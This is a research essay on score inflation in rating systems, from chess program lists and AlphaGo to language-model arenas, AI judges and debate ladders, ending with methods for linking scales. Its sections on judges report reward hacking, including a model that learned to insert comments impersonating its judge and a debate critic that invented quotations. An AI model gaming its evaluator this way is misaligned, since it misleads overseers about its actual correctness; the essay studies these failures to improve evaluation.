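Tomic illustrated this by treating each improvement as a one-unit step in space. Two steps along a single dimension put a program 2 units from its starting point. If each step can go along either of two dimensions, the program ends up either 2 or $\sqrt{2}$ units away, and Tomic's average is 1.80. With three dimensions, it is 1.71. These averages count a step along each of two dimensions as a single case, although the steps can happen in either order. Counting both orders lowers the averages to 1.71 and 1.61, which makes the effect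 slightly stronger. This is only an analogy, because distance in a space of skills is not a win rate, and Tomic's post contains no game results.

The remedy was to change the 400 in the Elo formula. Written for a rating gap, with $P$ as the score of A against B, the formula is

$$R_A - R_B = F \log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$$

and chess uses $F = 400$. Tomic proposed a smaller $F$ for games between programs, probably between 200 and 300, to be estimated by least squares from human–computer games at both ends of the list. A 76% score would then mean a gap of 125 points at $F = 250$, instead of 200.

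An invented example shows how this differs from a cut. Suppose $F$ should be 250, and the list agrees with human ratings at 2100.

| Program | Listed | After a 100-point cut | Refitted with $F = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2700 | 2600 | 2475 |
| Middle | 2100 | 2000 | 2100 |
| Bottom | 1700 | 1600 | 1850 |

The cut leaves the top program 125 points too high, makes a correct middle rating too low, and takes the bottom program from 150 points too low to 250 too low. It is also only a temporary fix, because every 100 points the best program gains on the list correspond to only 62.5 against people, so the excess builds up again as programs improve. This would lead to repeated cuts, although other causes could too.

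SSDF lowered every rating by 100 points in its list of 4 August 2000, ten weeks after Tomic's post. It could not have estimated Tomic's factor from Koroljow's data anyway, because the data covered only fairly fast machines and left out the bottom of the list.

### Whether human games bore this out

Some people objected to comparing the ratings with human ones. Albert Silver (1999), in *SSDF ratings are 100% accurate*, argued that the ratings were not inflated, because they correctly predicted how programs would score against others on the list and were never meant to measure anything else. Robert Hyatt, another participant in these debates, said that if monkeys played chess only with other monkeys, some could easily be rated above 2800. They were right that ratings from a closed pool only measure strength relative to that pool. But SSDF had used games against humans to set the level of its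 list and had told readers to expect human-like ratings, so it was fair to check whether the ratings matched human ones.

A later check seemed to support the list. *How accurate are computer ratings compared to Fide Human ratings?* (raylopez99, 2010) used three matches between a program and a person to calculate the human rating each program had earned. Shredder 9 came out 54 points above its listed rating, while Shredder 7 was 28 below and Rebel 10 was 6 below. However, SSDF had already subtracted the 100 points by then, so the agreement supports the corrected ratings, not the old ones. The matches were also short. Shredder 9 scored 18 out of 20, and one more point for its opponent would have lowered the estimate by about 70.

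The three results don't support Tomic either. Shredder 9 and Rebel 10 were 165 points apart on the list and 225 apart in the human matches. This is the opposite of dilation, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance.

A program's human rating also depended on which humans it played. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, the chess statistician Sonas (2003) reported that Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two events in Argentina. One field was 120 points weaker, so Shredder earned a rating of about 2740 in one event and 2620 in the other. Sonas had also found signs that the strongest programs generally did worse than expected against much weaker people and better than expected against players above 2600. When a scale is anchored with only a few human opponents, the choice of opponents can therefore change the ratings.

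Twenty years after Tomic, two people who test chess programs were still arguing about the size of the effect. Laskos (2020), in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, put the dilation at 1.5 for programs rated between 2600 and 3500, so that 300 points on a computer list equal 200 among people. That corresponds to $F \approx 267$, which is inside Tomic's range, though Laskos called the estimate a hunch without proof. Laskos's experience with weaker programs contradicted Tomic. Micro-Max, a tiny program rated about 1900 on another computer list, seemed to play at 1500 at most against a person, partly because it repeated its moves and a person could replay a winning game. A single factor can't convert the whole list to human ratings, because the gaps between programs are too large at the top and too small lower down.

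Larry Kaufman, co-author of the chess program Komodo, doubted that the stretching still existed. He thought FIDE's old minimum rating of 2200 had squeezed human ratings together and made the computer list look too wide by comparison, but the minimum had since fallen to 1000. He also pointed out that nobody could check the factor much above 2800, because hardly anyone is rated that high and the few who are had not played recorded games against programs. The human rating scale has also changed over time. By January 2024, in *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, Sonas described FIDE's own ratings as "too spread out".

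The seven cuts show that the level kept drifting, but the evidence that the unit caused the drift is weaker. Tomic's account fits the pattern at the top of the list, but a changing human scale could explain part of that pattern, and nobody appears to have collected enough human games across the whole range to separate the two explanations.

### Dilation between generations of programs

Ratings from games between programs can be misleading even when they aren't compared with human ratings. In January 2026 De Billoëz, in *Real engine ELO*, asked how the program Stockfish 17.1 could have almost 3800 points at fast time limits and 3600 at slower ones. John Kominek, who runs large tests of chess programs, replied that the ratings came from two unconnected pools, that each pool's ratings were correct for its own members, and that fast games spread the programs' ratings further apart.

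Kominek also objected to the word "inflation". Human ratings can inflate because federations update them game by game, and each newcomer brings points into the pool. Modern computer lists fit all results at once, so they have no pool of points that can grow. Kominek prefers "compression" and "dilation", which describe the fault more exactly, but dilation still inflates scores. If Laskos's factor of 1.5 is right, a new program that gains 300 points on the list has gained 200 against people, and the other 100 are inflation.

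Kominek's experiment on New Year's Day 2023 shows how far ratings can go wrong when few games connect different systems. Kominek limited how many positions Stockfish could examine per move and repeatedly doubled the limit. At limits up to $2^{18}$ positions (about 262,000), different versions of Stockfish played each other in tens of thousands of games. At higher limits, each version played only against itself with a larger or smaller limit.

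The ratings of versions 10 and 11, which judged positions by hand-written rules, rose past 4000 and showed no sign of levelling off. Those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use a neural network, levelled off at around 3600. Under the Elo formula, a 400-point lead predicts a 91% score for the older program, yet Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 in an actual match. Version 10 was also rated somewhat above version 11, but when Kominek later had those two play each other at $2^{29}$ positions per move, version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50.

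This happened because the newer versions had learned to draw certain openings every time. If half the games are certain draws, even a perfect opponent can score only 75%, which caps the measured gap at 191 points. Each doubling of the limit therefore earned the newer versions fewer points. The older versions still made mistakes at lower limits that they could exploit at higher ones, so their gains added up. Sampling error contributed little, and Kominek warned that such distortions can be much larger than the published error bars. Kominek advises keeping many direct games between versions, both stronger and weaker. SSDF did something similar when it bought faster test computers and played the old machines against the new ones.

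Draws may also explain part of the mismatch with human ratings. Strong human players sometimes accept a quick draw with a weaker opponent, for example to secure third prize, while programs play on. This would make gaps between people look smaller than gaps between programs of the same quality as those people, even if the number of dimensions were the same for both.

### AlphaGo and handicap stones

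Go players also measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. In May 2017 David Silver, lead researcher on Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, gave such figures for its successive versions, as Okun reported from the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen. The 2015 version, AlphaGo Fan, could give four stones to the best earlier software. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could give AlphaGo Fan three, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

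Silver cautioned that these stones might not convert directly into human handicaps, so adding them up may not show that Master could give six stones to anyone AlphaGo Fan could play evenly. Professionals at the summit suggested a possible reason is that AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead. A copy that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent back into the game, whereas a person would have held on to the lead.

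Results with people were irregular as well. A forum post quoted by seberle in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* recalls a series between Leela Zero, an open program of the same type, and the Go professional known as Haylee. The program beat her soundly in even games and when she had a two-stone handicap. With three stones she won easily, because Leela Zero began to play silly moves.

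DeepMind had results against human players to anchor its ratings. *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* lists AlphaGo Fan at 3144 points and AlphaGo Lee at 3739, slightly above the professionals they had beaten, who were rated roughly 3000 and 3600. Leela Zero's developers rated it only from games against its earlier versions, and its website showed a rating of about 15,000. A reply in *How strong is leela zero actually?* put its real strength near that of AlphaGo Master, which had 4858 points on DeepMind's scale. The two scales have different zero points, which explains part of the difference, but nobody could have worked out from the 15,000 rating how strong Leela Zero was against people.

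*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusual strategy that beat superhuman Go programs and that people could learn and use without a computer's help. A program with a large lead over strong human players can therefore still lose to a weak one who has the right plan.

### What carries over to language models

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, so biased judging can't explain why SSDF's chess ratings drifted from human ones. Evaluations of language models add the biases of voters and AI judges to the other problems. An operator should therefore not expect a leaderboard based on preferences to stay better anchored to human performance than SSDF's ratings did.

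People also played rated chess games against machines, which directly linked the human and machine rating pools. For language models, the closest equivalent is the human deliverables in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval-AA resembles the Swedish computer chess rating list without its games against people.

Tomic's diagnosis is a hypothesis to test for language models. Many of them learn from similar data by similar methods, so they may well differ from each other in fewer ways than workers do. The size of the effect does not carry over from chess. Laskos guessed a factor of 1.5 for strong chess programs, while the rough comparison of GDPval-AA with GDPval gave about three. Chess is also a single activity. Model-versus-model scores might exaggerate a model's lead on spreadsheets and understate it on legal drafting, so one factor for a whole leaderboard is even less likely to work than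 one factor for a chess list. Estimating the factor and the zero requires systems that have results on both scales and lie far apart on them.

Language models are easier to anchor than chess programs in one respect. Once chess programs had overtaken the best players, there were no evenly matched human opponents left to fix the top of the rating scale. People can still judge a language model's work even when no person could have done it as well, as long as someone can check the result.

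## Evidence from arenas, AI judges and debate ladders

The evidence on whether leaderboard scores rise faster than usefulness is less direct for language models than for chess programs. Most of it comes from cases where a developer tried to raise a model's score and researchers then checked its answers against an answer key or software tests. Correctness is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but if a model's score rises on tasks that have right answers and it gets no more of them right, it has probably not become more useful.

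### Publishing the best of many variants

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a new model. If it enters all of them in an arena privately and publishes only the top scorer, the published rating will tend to be too high, because the top scorer was partly lucky. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented how much private testing Chatbot Arena allowed. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. (Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.)

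If the variants' measured scores follow a normal distribution, the expected top score among $N$ of them is

$$E[\text{top score}] = \mu + c_N\, s$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $c_N$ grows slowly: 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The size of the effect therefore depends mostly on $s$. Singh and colleagues simulated variants averaging 1,200 points. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, which would need an $s$ of 65 or 27. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an $s$ of about 5.

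Arena's figure is close to what chance alone would produce. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, its rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, or somewhat less when many votes are ties, so the ratings of 50 identical copies would spread out by about that much. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small live test with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena objected that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, and a 17-point gap is indeed unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20 points. The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in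 appeal, but it comes from a single pair.

As Arena says, the part of the gain that comes from luck fades as fresh votes come in. If the first 3,000 votes put a model 11 points too high, another 3,000 fresh votes halve the error, and 9,000 fresh votes bring it below 3 points. Arena said that if a model's developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

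The rest of the gain lasts, because a variant that voters really prefer will keep winning votes. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The gain carries over to a human-grounded measure only to the extent that the variants' appeal to voters tracks their results on that measure. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, the best of ten variants will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in appeal to voters but only about 0.5 above average on the human-grounded measure. Nobody appears to have published this correlation for any company's variants. Selection biases scores upwards, and luck accounts for only a small part of the bias, but it is unknown how much of the rest is inflation.

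### Tuning for voters

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, is the best-known case of a developer tuning a model for an arena. Meta had publicised a high rank for a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, changed its policies and added the version Meta had actually released, which The Decoder (2025) found in 32nd place on 12 April.

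The fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference between the two versions because, as The Decoder also noted, the score gaps between models were often marginal. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a very small fraction of the votes can change which models come first. The case also doesn't prove score inflation, since there are no published results for both versions on a human-grounded measure. It does show that a developer can move a model many places by tuning it for voters, and that a buyer who relied on the first ranking would have received a different model from the one ranked.

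In a related test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena battles. On Arena-Hard, the AI-judged test that draws its prompts from the arena, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a total gain of about 204 Elo points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

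Arena objected that no person voted in this experiment, so it can't establish a gain on Arena itself. That is fair, but the result is still evidence about AI-judged leaderboards. MMLU is also a poor measure of useful work. A model may learn from arena data how to handle the requests people actually make, a real improvement that an exam would miss. Still, a 204-point gain with no improvement in tested knowledge is a good reason to ask for a human-grounded result before believing a similar jump on a leaderboard.

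Length and formatting are the features of voters' taste that researchers have examined most closely. With LMSYS's style terms, the predicted chance of a win is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k)}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length, and $\beta_k$ is how strongly that feature sways voters. The ratings $\xi$ estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, contrary to many users' experience. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

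Some of the original gaps between models therefore came from presentation, but the correction doesn't show how much of that was undeserved. An answer may be longer because it covers something the shorter one left out, and then the regression attributes real quality to style. The regression may also miss other habits that please voters. Arena acknowledged that a later correction for emotional tone was observational and open to unobserved confounders. Scale AI's rival arena also corrects for loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

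In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. But in *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt found that pairwise comparisons do rank models in order of accuracy. Both findings can hold because judges can miss many errors and still favour the more accurate model over thousands of comparisons, as long as their mistakes don't consistently favour the less accurate one. However, a correct ranking does not show that the gaps between the models' scores are the right size.

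### Biases in AI judges

AI judges also prefer longer responses, and training can strengthen this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested two small open models at successive stages of their training by having them decide which of two stories was more creative. The weight OLMo-2 gave to the difference in length rose from 0.005 before this training to 0.108 after the last stage, and Zephyr's rose from 0.121 to 0.202. Models trained against such judges learn to write more. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), training under several AI judges made responses much longer, although with one judge a length penalty kept them short without lowering the reward.

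Judges can also favour models from their own family. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini scored models from its own family about one point higher on a ten-point scale than judges from other families did. Explanations that accompanied a wrong answer scored 2.1 to 3.4 points lower than those that accompanied a right one, so a one-point family bonus could offset 30% to 50% of the penalty for being wrong.

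When a judge grades against an absolute standard, its strictness determines how high the scores are. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 120 customer-service episodes. In eleven of these, the agent made a premature commitment, meaning it acted before it should have. GPT-4.1 passed nine of the eleven, and ten when given the policy document. A stronger reasoning model with the same document failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had marked as fully correct. Switching from the first judge to the second would make every agent look much worse, even if the agents had not changed.

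A panel of judges reduces these problems less than one might expect, because different judges make some of the same mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had three models from the Qwen and Gemma families judge programs that had failed their software tests. All three accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent. Contestants trained on data similar to the judges' may make the same mistakes that the judges overlook.

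A bias of constant size distorts the ranking but does not by itself make scores rise over time. It inflates later scores only if newer models have more of whatever the judge favours than older ones did. This would happen if answers got longer with each generation, or if training rewarded models for satisfying a judge.

### Training against a judge

The idea that optimisation can break a score goes back to work on *reward models*, which predict how much people will like an answer and which developers use in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones, the proxies, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and watched both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised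 by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the stand-in's score followed roughly

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. The true gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$, with the proxy score still going up. Suppose an operator works out how leaderboard points convert into useful work from models that developers have optimised only lightly. The same conversion would then flatter models that developers have pushed further along the curve.

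Recent experiments with AI judges look worse, because the initial improvement is often missing. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer grade-school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the answer key, and train on its verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two smaller models on the same kind of problem against a range of separate judges. The table gives some of the results. In the last row, Zhou did no training and picked whichever of 16 candidate programs the judge preferred.

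| Experiment | Judge accepts, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou: 4B model judging itself | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% |
| Wang: 0.5B model, weak 1B judge | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Wang: 0.5B model, 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Wang: 0.5B model, 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Wang: 1.5B model, 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Zhou: best of 16 programs | 47% → 88% | 27% → 29% |

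Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than four percentage points, averaged over repeated runs. Better judges reduced the losses without producing gains. In a typical error, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

To check whether these small models could learn any more maths, both researchers repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Zhou's model gained about three points of accuracy, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and its true accuracy did not grow. Wang's larger model gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of improvement was due to the judge. Wang's smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its rows are weaker evidence than they look, though they still show the judge's approval rising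 without any improvement in accuracy.

Zhou's 74-point gap between approval and accuracy is a stress test, and a short calculation shows why. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. With normal reasoning, the model was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Leaderboards that use very hard tasks to separate the best models are therefore the most exposed to overrating, at least when their judges have no reference answer.

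Larger models show the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton would have predicted. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The model learned to exploit that version faster, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. This is a single result from one set-up, but it is a warning for leaderboards, most of which also rely on choosing between two answers.

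Evidence is mixed on whether leaderboard operators can avoid this problem by using a judge that no developer trains against. Zhou's trained model also fooled judges that were not used in its training. Llama's acceptance of its wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and that of a larger Qwen model rose from 57% to 77%. When Zhou trained against three judges at once and rewarded only unanimous approval, a fourth judge left out of the training was fooled more than before. By contrast, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that tricks that worked on a small training judge, such as very long replies and repeated reassurance, were less effective on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Fluent wrong answers can therefore still fool a new judge, though cruder tricks may not.

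Zhou found one change that helped a great deal. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only instructed to recompute the solution. But the judge must be able to solve the problem itself. Committing to an answer first worsened the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge of code, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out most reports, designs and advice.

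These experiments show that training a model against an AI judge can raise its scores from that judge without making its answers more correct. They do not show how much of the rise in any public leaderboard's scores comes from this. It could plausibly contribute, because developers use AI judges in training and habits learned from one judge can carry over to another. But none of the experiments followed a commercial model from training to its leaderboard rank and then to its use in people's work.

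### When a debater's rating tracks the truth

In a debate ladder, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The ratings measure persuasiveness. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that more persuasive debaters also led the judge to more correct verdicts. The debaters could read a short story that the judge could not, but a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, mostly by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive, and rated them in a tournament. Debaters then argued against copies of themselves, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating.

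Their method gives each debater two further ratings, $E^C$ for when it defends the correct answer and $E^I$ for when it defends the incorrect one. If a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy should be

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the debater's two ratings, whereas its place on the ladder reflects both. If a debater is rated 1,100 when defending right answers and 1,000 when defending wrong ones, the judge is right 64% of the time. If training adds 150 points to both ratings, the debater climbs the ladder and the judge is still right 64% of the time. If training instead adds 100 points to the first rating and 200 to the second, the debater climbs just as far, but the judge is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Whenever a debater improves at least as much at defending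 wrong answers as at defending right ones, it climbs the ladder without making the judge more accurate.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the advantage of the correct side grew as debaters became more persuasive. But when a single "consultant" argued for an assigned answer without an opponent, more persuasive consultants led the judge to more mistakes. Khan and colleagues also tested human judges, who were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. The human trials compared ways of arguing rather than debaters of different strengths, so the evidence linking rating to accuracy comes from AI judges.

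The link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy proved weaker on other tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) rated five debaters and found that stronger ones led to only marginally higher judge accuracy. The link was clearer when the judge couldn't see the source text and had to rely on the debaters for information. On maths, science and logic questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, the debaters differed less both in rating and in their effect on accuracy. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's verdicts, which is the pattern rating inflation would produce on a debate ladder.

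Unlike those debaters, the ones in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) were trained to win. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with them than with the less-trained version. For consultants, skill and judge accuracy were again unrelated.

Later work has clarified when debate helps a judge, but not how strongly accuracy rises with a debater's rating. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and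 the judge checked much less once it had a critic's statement to summarise. It is reasonable to hypothesise that the same pattern holds for other tasks, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

The 2026 experiment with Gemini also trained a model to debate, with one copy solving the problem and another attacking the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than they had without a critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. But the critic also won debates in ways that a ladder would have wrongly counted as skill. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading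 the question.

Models argue more persuasively for answers they already favour, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). This helps the judge when the favoured answer is correct but misleads it when the answer is wrong. The judge may therefore reach better verdicts in a field the model knows than in one it doesn't, even if the model's rating is the same in both.

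An operator can check for all of this by publishing separate ratings for the correct and incorrect sides on questions with known answers. If both ratings rise together, the gains reflect better rhetoric. Even a ladder that passes this check measures how well a judge can decide with the debaters' help, which is quite different from how well a debater would do a job.

### The missing regression

The most direct test would take a few dozen models, each with a leaderboard rating $R_i$ and a result on a human-grounded measure, and fit a line. If $H_i$ is a model's win rate against human experts, converting it to Elo units puts both on a comparable scale:

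$$R_i = a + b \cdot 400\log_{10}\frac{H_i}{1-H_i} + e_i$$

A slope $b$ of 1 would mean that the two units agree, and a slope above 1 would mean dilation. The residuals $e_i$ would show which models score higher than their work justifies. If the residuals grew with release date, or were largest for models from companies that tested many variants, that would be good evidence of inflation and its cause.

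No published study appears to have compared ratings from an arena, an AI-judged leaderboard or a debate ladder with human-grounded performance. Among the nearest studies, *JudgeArena* (2026) compares ratings from AI judges with ratings from human votes for 20 models, which tests one kind of preference against another. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) correlates Arena ratings with skills estimated from benchmark results. The rank correlations are 0.70 for general language understanding and 0.65 for factual questions in specialist domains, but only 0.25 for instruction following and −0.81 for a group of tasks about logical entailment and bias. Voters evidently reward some of these skills much more than others, but the skills were all estimated from benchmarks, not from people's work.

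Two further studies reached more pessimistic conclusions. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, ranked models with more than 70 billion parameters by average benchmark score and by helpfulness. The two rankings correlated at only 0.15 or 0.04, depending on which reward model rated helpfulness. But no humans rated these models' answers, so the low correlations could reflect faults in the reward models as much as in the benchmarks.

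Even a high correlation would not rule out inflation, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly at any positive slope. The rough comparison of GDPval-AA with GDPval suggests a slope well above 1, but it used only two models. A line fits any two points exactly, so there are no residuals from which to estimate the slope's error.

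## Linking the two scales with common items or common systems

An operator who has scores for five or more systems on both scales can estimate how to convert one scale into the other and how large the conversion error may be. Testing bodies have long dealt with the same problem, because students who take an exam in spring answer different questions from those who take it in autumn, and both groups expect comparable scores.

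### Two groups and a shared set of questions

Suppose the spring and autumn forms of an exam each have 40 questions of their own and share another 20, called *anchor items*. The spring group averages 28 out of 40 on its own questions and 12 out of 20 on the anchors. The autumn group averages 28 and 14. The autumn group did better on the anchors but no better on its own questions, so the autumn form was probably harder.

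The anchors also show roughly how much harder the autumn form is. If the standard deviation is 4 on the anchors and 8 on the other questions, the autumn group is half a standard deviation ahead, which is about 4 questions on a full form. The spring group would have averaged about 24 on the autumn form, so a 24 in autumn is equivalent to about a 28 in spring. Testing bodies call this the *non-equivalent groups with anchor test* design. The groups can differ in ability, but each anchor has to be equally hard for students of equal ability in both groups.

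Two editions of an AI benchmark that share some tasks fit this design, with models in place of students. An arena and a panel of experts usually share no tasks, but the operator can put the same models through both and use them as the link. Testing bodies can seldom do this with people, because people get tired and learn from the first test, whereas a model with fixed weights does not.

### Why most AI cases allow linking but not equating

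*Linking* converts scores from one scale to another. *Equating* is the strict case in which the converted scores are interchangeable with scores on the other scale. Psychometricians usually set five conditions for equating, and an arena paired with expert grading meets at most one of them.

| Condition for equating | Arena votes and expert grading |
|---|---|
| Both tests measure the same ability | Voters choose the answer they like; experts grade finished work |
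| Both scores are equally reliable | A model may have thousands of votes but only 220 graded tasks |
| Converting a score there and back returns the original | Depends only on the method of conversion |
| Test-takers have no reason to prefer either test | A developer that tuned its model for voters would prefer the arena |
| Every group of test-takers gives the same conversion | Models from different companies may need different conversions |

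A converted arena rating predicts how a typical system with that rating would do on the human-grounded measure, but a particular system may do much better or worse. Equating is realistic for two editions of one benchmark if its developers draw both at random from the same pool of tasks and score them the same way.

### Mean–sigma linking

The simplest method assumes that the scales differ only in origin and unit. If $x$ is a system's arena rating and $y$ its human-grounded score, then every common system satisfies

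$$y = Ax + B$$

Averaging over the common systems gives $\bar{y} = A\bar{x} + B$. Adding a constant does not change a standard deviation, so the standard deviations satisfy $s_y = A s_x$. Solving the two equations gives

$$A = \frac{s_y}{s_x}, \qquad B = \bar{y} - A\bar{x}$$

In this invented example, experts compared five systems' work with professionals' work. The operator converted the results to Elo units and set the professionals at 1,000, as the Remote Labor Index does.

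| System | Arena rating | Human-grounded score | Converted from arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1200 | 1000 | 1001 |
| Q | 1280 | 1050 | 1048 |
| R | 1350 | 1090 | 1090 |
| S | 1420 | 1130 | 1132 |
| T | 1500 | 1180 | 1179 |
| Newcomer | 1600 | not measured | 1239 |

The five arena ratings have a mean of 1350 and a standard deviation of 104.7, and the human-grounded scores have a mean of 1090 and a standard deviation of 62.3. So $A = 62.3/104.7 \approx 0.595$ and $B \approx 1090 - 0.595 \times 1350 \approx 287$.

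A newcomer rated 1600 in the arena maps to about 1239 on the human-grounded scale, where its 100-point lead over system T shrinks to about 60 points. Arena voters would prefer the newcomer to T 64% of the time, but the link predicts that experts would prefer it only 58% of the time. Gaps in this arena are 1.7 times as large as they should be, which is equivalent to using 400 in the Elo formula where 238 would be right. The value 238 happens to fall in the range Tomic proposed for chess programs.

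The conversion also shows how a model compares with human professionals, which arena ratings alone do not. A score of 1239 is 239 points above the professionals, so experts should prefer the new model's work to a professional's about 80% of the time.

Mean–sigma linking uses only means and standard deviations, so $A$ and $B$ would be the same even if the five human-grounded scores were in reverse order, with the arena's weakest system doing the best work. Operators should therefore plot the pairs and check the correlation before computing $A$ and $B$. The correlation is almost 1 in this example, but real arenas are unlikely to match that.

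When the correlation is lower, ordinary regression gives a different line from mean–sigma. With a correlation of 0.8, regressing $y$ on $x$ gives a slope of 0.48, while regressing $x$ on $y$ and inverting the result gives 0.74. The mean–sigma slope of 0.595 lies between them. Mean–sigma gives the same line in both directions, so it suits publishing a common scale. Regressing $y$ on $x$ is better for predicting one system's result as accurately as possible.

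Noise in the scores also affects $A$, because it adds to the standard deviations. Suppose each human-grounded score has a standard error of 20 points and each arena rating has a standard error of 5. Subtracting the variance from these errors lowers $A$ from 0.595 to 0.570. Human grading is usually the noisier measure, and in that case an uncorrected link understates the dilation.

### How far to trust the converted score

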